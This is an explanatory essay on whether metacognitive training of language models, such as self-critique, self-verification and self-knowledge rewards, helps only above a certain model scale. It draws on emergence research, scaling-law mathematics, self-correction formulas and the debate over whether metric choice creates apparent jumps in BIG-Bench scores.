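# Does metacognitive training work only above a certain model scale? Emergent abilities and the forecasting of AI progress

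## What emergence and metacognitive training mean

Metacognitive training is any training meant to improve a language model's monitoring or control of its own thinking, for example by teaching it to check its answers. An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and large ones have, and that extrapolation from the small ones would not have predicted. Emergence matters for metacognitive training because researchers usually try new training methods on small models first, since large ones are expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a method fails on a small model, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the method is bad or needs a larger model.

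Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. They had a model solve mathematics problems and then write a critique of each solution, judging whether it was right. They then trained the model further on the critiques with correct verdicts. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this barely raised the average score on four tests of mathematics and science, from 42.0% to 42.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters went from 58.5% to 61.7%, and one with 14 billion from 68.1% to 69.8%.

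Wang and colleagues' result at 7 billion parameters suggests that their method would also work on a model a hundred times larger than the smallest one they tested. But the gain at 14 billion was smaller than at 7 billion, even as a share of the errors left to remove (about 5%, against 8%). Results from three model sizes do not settle what would happen at 150 billion.

A different training method did work on a small model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Its accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. It also solved slightly more problems than a copy trained to solve them (21.7% against 20.2%, averaged over six benchmarks). The two teams started from different small models, so the comparison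 is loose, but model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure in the first experiment.

### Training, scale and scaling laws

A language model starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After the predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next token slightly more probable. The pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

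Developers then refine the model in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as the critiques in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check against a known answer, as in Chen and colleagues' training.

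Both teams used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets credit based on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is one way a method's success could depend on what the model can already do. Even so, another 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 47.3% to 50.7% when Wang and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded good reflection. They ran that stage only on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters because they lacked the computing resources to test more.

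Scale is the size of a training effort. It can be measured by the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens of training data (D), or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. For standard models, pretraining compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Models can be similar on one measure and differ on another. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, used similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. "A hundred times larger" is therefore ambiguous. A model with a hundred times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute if it is trained on the same text, but ten thousand times the compute if the amount of text grows in proportion.

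A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss or score from its scale. The best known comes from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β come from the fit. Since α is about one third, a hundredfold increase in parameters cuts the first penalty to roughly a fifth. Curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast the loss of a much larger model fairly well.

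Forecasters usually want to know whether a model will be able to do specific things, such as add long numbers or find its own mistakes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University explains in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that loss falls smoothly, while scores on individual tasks are choppier. A scaling law fitted to pretraining also leaves out post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an increasing part of the progress since January 2025 has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

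### Emergent abilities and emergent techniques

The standard definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the curve stays near random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how changes in quantity become changes in kind. *Emergent Abilities* lists dozens of examples, including three-digit addition and answering questions in Persian.

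"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also extends the definition of emergence to techniques, which matters most for metacognitive training. A technique is emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Let Δ(s) be the score with the technique minus the score without it, for a model of scale s. For an emergent technique, Δ(s) is zero or negative in small models and positive in large ones. The scale at which it becomes positive is the technique's crossover scale.

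One case was instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. It made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved a model of 68 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Another case was metacognitive. Asking a model for the probability that its proposed answer was true worked better than a more standard measure of confidence only at 52 billion parameters. A "scratchpad" for intermediate results, however, already helped with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. The training compute at which the listed techniques start to help varies by a factor of more than a thousand, so an emergent technique doesn't necessarily require a giant model.

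These figures can also change. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, architectures or training procedures could lower it. Instruction fine-tuning had already shown this. Soon after the result at 68 billion parameters, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, and human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones. A crossover scale therefore depends on the technique, models, data and test used, and does not establish a minimum model size for the underlying skill.

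CSET points out that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the argument around it relies on both. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treated sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties in the best-known critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Either can occur without the other. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. A training method might harm every small model and then help a little more with each increase in scale. The change would be gradual, but a researcher with only small models would wrongly predict that the method harms large ones too.

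Unpredictability is the real obstacle when deciding whether to pay for a test on a large model. Sharpness matters more to people watching for dangerous abilities, because it determines how much warning they get. Sharpness is also more disputed than unpredictability. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the 2022 definition but notes that some of the jumps disappear when the scoring gives credit for partial improvement.

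### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Psychologists describe it as a loop of two processes, monitoring and control, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, uses the same division. Monitoring means judging one's own thinking, as when a model correctly reports that it does not know the answer to a trivia question. Control means acting on such a judgement, as when a model reaches a contradiction halfway through a geometry problem and switches to coordinates, or decides that its answer is good enough and stops.

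Monitoring and control can occur separately. A model may hold internal information that predicts its own failure and continue anyway, which the survey reports as a common finding. A model that revises every answer has control of a sort, but without monitoring it will spoil right answers while trying to fix wrong ones.

AI researchers use the word "metacognition" loosely. According to Liu and colleagues, it often means only that a model reflects on an output and revises it, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Some use it only for judging one's competence from internal signals, others only for changing strategy when a task's constraints change. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, apply it to learning. In their sense, a metacognitive agent assesses its abilities, plans what to learn next and evaluates how the learning went.

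"Metacognitive training" refers to a family of methods. Researchers may fine-tune a model on self-critiques or reward it for correct verdicts. They may also train it to state a confidence that matches its accuracy, or to predict, before starting, how long a solution will be and how likely it is to succeed.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train monitoring alone. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. The model earns one point for answering correctly and another if its claim about knowing the answer matches whether it answered correctly. If they rewarded only the match, a model could earn the point by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying it doesn't know. They train the model by making many copies with small random changes to the parameters, scoring each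 copy, and moving the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well.

### Three claims about size

Somebody who believes that metacognitive training works only above a certain scale could mean any of these:

- Larger models have more metacognitive ability before anyone trains them for it.
- Training can instil metacognitive ability only in larger models.
- Metacognitive training improves performance on tasks only in larger models.

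Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for another. The table shows results before and after training, by number of parameters. Self-knowledge is Park and colleagues' measure of how well a model's "yes, I know" separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A score of 0 is chance, 1 is moderate and 2.5 is close to perfect.

| Training and measure | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
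|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critiques, problems solved (Wang and colleagues) | 42.0% → 42.5% | – | 58.5% → 61.7% | 68.1% → 69.8% |
| Reward for verdicts, correct verdicts (Chen and colleagues) | 45.6% → 62.3% | 59.8% → 65.7% | 64.5% → 69.5% | – |
| Reward for self-knowledge, self-knowledge (Park and colleagues) | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 | – |
| The same training, trivia answered correctly | 42.9% → 41.9% | 35.7% → 51.2% | 50.4% → 60.7% | – |

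Before training, self-knowledge rises with size in these models, which are all from the Qwen family. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models' internal activity. The average accuracy of simple classifiers at detecting states such as "this is a test" from that activity rose from 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.85 at 14 billion and about 1.00 at 30 billion. The paper describes this rise both as a phase transition and as gradual, and five models are too few to tell which it is. Size is not the only factor, since a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored only 0.04 on self-knowledge before training, below the smallest Qwen model. Liu and colleagues find the association between size and metacognitive ability fairly consistent across studies, but it rests on few data points, mostly from models under 9 billion parameters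 and from commercial models of undisclosed size.

Even so, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the skill with training. It scored 0.93, about the same as the trained 7-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's much more capable GPT 5.2, which scored 0.94 without such training. The second claim therefore looks false for this kind of monitoring. But knowing whether one knows a fact is a modest skill, and the result may not extend to harder ones, such as finding the flaw in a long proof.

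Task performance is harder to interpret. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model learned to monitor itself but its accuracy did not improve, while the two larger models gained 10 to 15 points, as the third claim predicts. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so better monitoring may not have caused the gains. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored lower than the 1.5-billion one before training, so some of its gain may be elicitation, meaning that training brought out an ability it already had.

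The survey also mentions a reported "capacity threshold" of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Below it, prompting a reasoning model to reflect can make its answers worse, because the model introduces new errors while fixing old ones. Since that result concerns prompting, it does not show whether a small model would still do this after being trained in how to reflect.

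## Mathematical arguments: smooth progress that looks sudden, and thresholds that could be real

### How exact match makes smooth progress look sudden

An ability can seem to appear suddenly even though the models are improving steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed how in 2023 with a short calculation. Suppose that the right answer is k tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only when every token is right, so the expected score is about p^k. With ten tokens:

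| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Right tokens out of ten, on average | Exact-match score (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The second improvement is half the size of the first when measured by the number of correct tokens, but more than four times as large when measured by exact match. A graph of the exact-match scores therefore makes the ability look as if it appeared suddenly.

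The score is also more predictable than it looks. Since the loss on a token is −log(p), p^k equals e^(−k × loss). If the loss on these tokens follows a scaling law, a forecaster can extrapolate it and calculate a larger model's exact-match score before anyone trains the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose using a continuous metric, such as token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to change to make the answer right. In this example it is about 10 × (1 − p), which falls from 5 to 2 to 0.5 without a jump. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because they give credit only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. If the right option has a probability of 0.34 and a wrong one has 0.35, a tiny improvement turns a score of 0 into 1. The same improvement barely changes the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's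 probabilities and the outcome.

Short tests make the problem worse. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.001 has a 90% chance of getting nothing right. The test would have to be about 3,000 questions long for the model to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergent abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose gradually. When they gave credit only for getting several digits right together, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When they rescored published results from language models, many of the jumps disappeared.

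In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) calculated how much exact-match scoring can delay the appearance of an ability. Suppose the chance of an error on each part of an answer shrinks in proportion to scale^(−α). An answer with k parts then needs up to k^(1/α) times the scale to reach the same pass mark as an answer with one part. With ten parts and an α of one third, as in the Chinchilla formula, the factor is up to 1,000, and for a pass mark of 50% it is about 420. They also tested a panel of language models on problems whose answers have several fields. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single system scored well above the rest, while partial-credit scores rose smoothly.

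A test of metacognition can have the same all-or-nothing form. Suppose a model has to check a ten-step solution and gets credit only if it judges every step correctly. If it judges each step correctly 80% of the time, it will get credit for 11% of solutions. A researcher might conclude that the model can hardly check its work.

The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If all ten tokens depend on one fact, the model gets them all right or all wrong, so exact-match accuracy equals p and the sharpening disappears. Real answers probably fall between these two cases, so p^k tends to exaggerate the effect.

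It matters more whether p really changes smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a huge variety of text, so the loss on one task could drop abruptly without visibly changing the average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. At least some of this evidence comes from following a single model through training, so it doesn't directly show what happens as models get larger.

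### When self-correction starts to help

A method can also seem to switch on at some scale. Take self-correction, and let a be a model's accuracy before revision, r the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and f the chance that it spoils a right one. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so revision gains (1 − a)r and loses af. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)r − af

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this is exact accounting and involves no theory of how revision works. The underlying split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones goes back at least to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). Here are two invented models:

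| | a | r | f | Gain, (1 − a)r | Loss, af | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Larger model | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |

Self-correction lowers the smaller model's score by one percentage point and raises the larger model's by three. If the larger model has 100 times as many parameters, and a, r and f change linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, Δ reaches zero at about 2.6 times the size of the smaller model. Three gradual changes are therefore enough to produce a crossover scale, without any abrupt change in the models at that size.

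The formula can also be written as Δ = (r + f) × (r/(r + f) − a), so revision helps only if a is below r/(r + f). That ratio is 0.33 for the smaller model, which starts at 0.4, and 0.75 for the larger one, which starts at 0.6. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats repeated revision of a single question, where the model sees only its latest answer and r and f stay the same from round to round. The chance of being right then moves towards r/(r + f), wherever it started. A model that starts above that level loses right answers faster than it corrects wrong ones.

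Self-correction can therefore stop helping as models improve. If the larger model's accuracy rose to 0.8 while r and f stayed the same, Δ would be −0.01 again. Reitich calculates that, to break even, r has to be 3 times f at 75% accuracy and 19 times f at 95%. Zhang (2026) notes in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that this is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

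The value of r also doesn't have to rise with scale. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up a problem wrongly, which are harder to repair than slips in calculation. Self-correction might therefore help only in a middle range of model sizes on a given test. A harder test would lower a and could make self-correction helpful again for the largest models.

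Metacognitive training can move the crossover by changing r and f. If training cut the smaller model's f from 0.10 to 0.03, Δ would be +0.018 with no increase in size. One way to do this is to improve monitoring, so that the model revises only the answers it doubts. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the formula to cover this case. If the model doubts a share h of its wrong answers and a share g of its right ones, then

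Δ = (1 − a)hr − agf

Suppose the smaller model doubts 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, and r and f are the same for the answers it doubts as for the rest. Then Δ is 0.018 − 0.012, or +0.006. Fairly weak monitoring is enough to turn the loss into a gain, but the gain is smaller than the one percentage point that Chen, Qu and Wang require to count selective revision as worthwhile.

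### What a change of metric can and cannot remove

A continuous metric can remove a jump, but on a single question it can't remove a crossover. Let q be the model's chance of answering correctly without a technique, and q′ its chance with the technique. Any metric that rises with the chance of a correct answer keeps q and q′ in the same order. Scoring with q^10 or log(q) instead of q changes the size of the difference, but not the model scale at which it reaches zero. A thresholded metric can hide the difference by giving both a zero, which makes a harmful or helpful technique seem to have no effect, but it can't make a harmful technique look helpful.

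Averaging over questions removes this guarantee. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. If self-correction changes those chances to 90% and 20%, average accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but the average of log(q) falls from −0.69 to −0.86, because log(q) drops steeply as q gets small. The model is then above the crossover scale when measured by accuracy but below it when measured by average log(q).

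The mix of questions also matters. Reitich had one model revise its answer after seeing another model's solution, and measured r and f on arithmetic problems of different depths. Predictions based on rates pooled across depths could fail when the test contained a different mix of depths. Using separate rates for each depth reduced the average error.

Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a mixed test can produce a jump by itself. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Three models of increasing size score 60%, 50% and 55% on the easy half, and 10%, 20% and 40% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 35%, 35% and 47.5%. The first two models appear equally capable, even though the second scores twice as high on the hard questions.

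Chen, Qu and Wang found a cruder way that scoring can change the sign of an effect. Researchers usually extract the final answer with a program, and count the answer as wrong if the program can't find one. If a model runs out of space before stating its first answer but then states a correct revised one, this counts as a repair, even though the model may not have changed its mind. When Chen, Qu and Wang ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of prompts, the apparent effect of self-correction reversed. Almost all of the difference came from extraction failures.

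The metric argument is therefore weaker against crossover scales than against jumps. If researchers extract answers properly and report results for each kind of question separately, a method that seems to harm small models probably does harm them. The crossover could still be predictable, because a researcher could measure a, r and f on several small models, extrapolate each, and calculate where Δ should turn positive.

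This requires a record of which answers changed, not just overall accuracy. In Reitich's example, GPT-4's score on 200 problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. It could have fixed any number of its nine original wrong answers, from none to all, and still ended with that score.

### Skills that a model either has or lacks

Extrapolating a, r and f works only if they change smoothly, and some theories imply that they might not. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in units called quanta, each a fact or small procedure that a network either has or lacks. In this model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks have room for more of them.

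Many small jumps, one for each quantum learned, can add up to a smooth scaling law. Suppose that the text requires the k-th most useful quantum with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A network that has learned the first n quanta incurs avoidable loss whenever the text requires one of the others. Their combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the avoidable part of the loss falls as N^−α.

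Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each, the network has to tell whether the number of 1s at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits is odd or even. As the networks got wider, they learned individual subtasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single scale, but more typically a token's loss improved at several. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

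*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds prerequisites to the theory. In this version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by how often the training examples require it. The difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For example, x^8 is much easier for a network that can already square numbers, since it only has to square three times.

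They tested this on artificial tasks by varying how often combined tasks appeared in the training data relative to their prerequisites. When the combined tasks appeared 1.1 times as often, the networks learned the prerequisites first. When they appeared 5 times as often, the networks learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently through a shortcut that bypassed the prerequisites.

If checking one's own answer is a quantum, and ordinary text rarely requires it, then models should acquire it late. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia. On their assumptions, a skill that the text requires a tenth as often would need a model with about eight times as many parameters. Metacognitive training makes the skill much more common in the training data, so it should lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot. Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to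 know what it knows, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that the skill is a single unit. Minniti and colleagues' result also suggests a risk that heavy training on verdicts would teach a model to judge solutions by a superficial feature, such as length, without learning to check them.

It would count against the theory if adding examples of checking to the training data did not lower the threshold, or if the probability of a correct verdict on individual questions rose gradually with scale. But its defenders could reply that checking depends on many quanta, which makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers can identify the quanta independently. Minniti and colleagues have begun to do this with a small network that turns numerals into English number names. They recovered candidate quanta from copies of the network saved at different points in training, and used these quanta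 to build a simpler model that reproduced much of the network's behaviour.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed in 2023 that complex abilities are combinations of simpler skills. The simplest version of this idea has the same arithmetic as exact match. Suppose that to repair a wrong answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and correct it. If these are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.4, r is 0.064. If each probability doubles to 0.8, r rises eightfold, to 0.51.

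A metric that gives partial credit would show smoother progress, but a model that finds its mistakes and can't correct them still gives users wrong answers. In this sense the threshold is real, even though someone who measured the component skills could have predicted it.

If a network acquires the components suddenly, even a continuous metric will show steps. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own skill with one shared by all the tasks. On one task they followed closely, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own skill, then dropped sharply when it learned the shared one.

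For metacognition, the composition theory predicts that r will rise more steeply with scale than any of its components, and that training will help most when it targets the weakest component. A small model that can correct mistakes but rarely notices them would gain a lot from training in monitoring and little from more practice at correcting. Some evidence supports treating the components as separate. Zhang cites earlier research in which the ability to correct an error, once someone had located it, did not imply the ability to find it.

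The theory would be wrong if models that reliably notice, locate and correct errors when tested on each step separately still failed to correct themselves, or if models that lack one of these abilities corrected themselves successfully. A modest departure from the product of the three probabilities would be weaker evidence against it, because the three are unlikely to be fully independent. The errors that are easiest for models to notice may also be the easiest for them to correct.

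### Percolation

Percolation theory is the mathematics of how links join points into clusters. When pairs of points in a very large set are linked at random, every cluster contains only a tiny fraction of the points as long as the average point has fewer than one link. Above that average, a giant cluster forms, containing about 18% of the points at an average of 1.1 links, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. The share of points in the largest cluster is a continuous quantity, so the choice of metric does not create this threshold.

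Lubana and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. As Zhao describes this kind of model, the points are regularities or concepts that a network has learned, and links join those it can combine. An ability appears when enough of them connect into a giant cluster that the network can use for the task. Whether an ability appears depends on how much the network has learned and connected, and training data could affect this as much as the number of parameters does.

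The transition is perfectly sharp only with infinitely many points. Zhao explains that every finite system can have a smooth curve, and that the curves get steeper as the systems grow. Gradual improvement across a few models therefore doesn't rule out percolation. A proper test would check whether the rise narrows in larger systems by the amount the theory predicts.

If metacognition worked like percolation, models would first learn to check their work in isolated areas, such as arithmetic or a particular programming language. Above the threshold, learning to check work in one area would help in many others at once. Metacognitive training on mathematics alone would then greatly improve a large model's judgement in law or medicine but barely improve a small model's. An experiment on small models could therefore badly underestimate the method if it measured only transfer to other subjects.

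Evidence that transfer spreads gradually, one subject at a time, with no narrowing in larger systems, would count against this theory. So would finding that the threshold stays the same after researchers remove most of the training examples that connect different subjects. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't yet give a crossover scale for any real model. Zhao lists forecasting such thresholds from small-scale results and internal measurements as an open problem.

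## Benchmark scores across published models

### The 2022 catalogue

Wei and colleagues compiled their 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities from published results and trained no models themselves. The results came mainly from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in roughly the same way. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training.

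The best-known case is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then began to improve at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition alone of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The catalogue puts the threshold at 13 billion, but nearly all of the rise came between 13 and 175 billion. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, noted the jump, but the GPT-3 family had no model between those two sizes to show where it happened.

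The pattern also appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing. The largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did much better.

Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took even more compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected this was because the model reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a similarly large model that could use the context on both sides of a word. PaLM later scored above chance without that change. Its score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter model and the 540-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

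Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collaborative test suite. They classed 58 as improving smoothly with scale and 25 as emergent in GPT-3 or LaMDA. Other tasks emerged only in PaLM, some were beyond every model's ability to beat chance, and about 40 fitted none of these categories. Task type was a poor predictor of which abilities would appear suddenly. Logical reasoning tasks were not especially likely to be emergent, and mathematical tasks were relatively unlikely to be.

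Sorting the tasks also took judgement. Wei and colleagues put a task about the periodic table among those with smooth improvement, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that BIG-Bench's creators had found a sudden jump on it.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the choice of metric explained jumps like these. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When answers were four or five digits long, exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. After generating many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically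 with the length of the answer, as the p^k formula predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results for the other model families, which the researchers couldn't query. For each combination of task, metric and family, they calculated an emergence score, which is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced high emergence scores. Multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that other researchers had labelled by hand.

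The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all tasks do, the two metrics would account for most emergent abilities even if the choice of metric made no difference. Rescoring is stronger evidence. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, although Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in that test.

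Berti and colleagues also object that the cutoff for emergence, a score above 100, was too high. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. Their suggested alternative, a score of 20 to 100, would exclude this example too. The objection weakens the count of 5 metrics out of 39 but doesn't affect the hand-labelled list or the rescoring.

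Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported emergence. Besides the experiment with handwritten digits, they trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the network's narrowest layer widened, but when they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

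In an interview, Miranda, one of the three researchers, compared this to an interventional experiment because they changed one variable and showed that it caused the jump. The experiment proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. The rescored arithmetic is better evidence for that second claim.

Selection may also explain some of the reported emergent abilities. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, and some would look emergent by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the way researchers analysed the results had probably produced the reported emergent abilities, but they did not conclude that language models can't have them.

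### How well the replies hold up

The catalogue's lead author, Jason Wei, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use to them. Berti and colleagues add that token edit distance can reward bad arithmetic. If a model writes 2724 instead of 9724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Miranda, however, points out that schools give partial credit to a student who forgets to carry a one.

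The right metric depends on its purpose. Someone using a model as a calculator needs exact answers, while a forecaster needs a metric that improves steadily enough to extrapolate and a way to convert it into the score that users care about.

That conversion is the weak point of the metric argument. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in LaMDA models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would rise. Wei wrote in the later reply that a smooth measure that could predict this would be very significant, but that there was no substantial evidence of one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the critique doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when.

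Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the mathematics of the critique but not its conclusion. It compares a model to an athlete who jumps a little higher each month and eventually clears a one-metre hurdle. We know the height of the hurdle, but we don't know how to break many real tasks into steps until someone has solved them. A forecaster could therefore predict a future model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

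This objection seems right. The p^k formula gives a forecast only if the forecaster knows how many things have to go right and how quickly the model will improve at each. Both are easy to estimate for three-digit addition, but not for finding the flaw in a long proof.

Some evidence suggests that the loss itself can also change abruptly. On a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, LaMDA's loss began to fall much faster at about the scale where its score rose, and Wei argues that this would have been hard to predict. BIG-Bench's partial-credit metrics also jumped on three tasks with written answers, including this one. That is weaker evidence, because a partial-credit metric isn't necessarily smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated one of them, ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlap with reference texts, and found that it fell sharply with small increases in the error rate. The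 change in the loss is harder to attribute to the choice of metric, but it comes from one task in one model family.

Wei and colleagues also argued that exact match on long answers couldn't be the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests. This is a good reply to the argument about long answers but not to the one about thresholds, since multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing.

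Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the right option's probability from 0.20 to 0.35, but also raises a wrong option's from 0.30 to 0.40. Its answer is still wrong, even though its loss on the question falls from 1.61 to 1.05.

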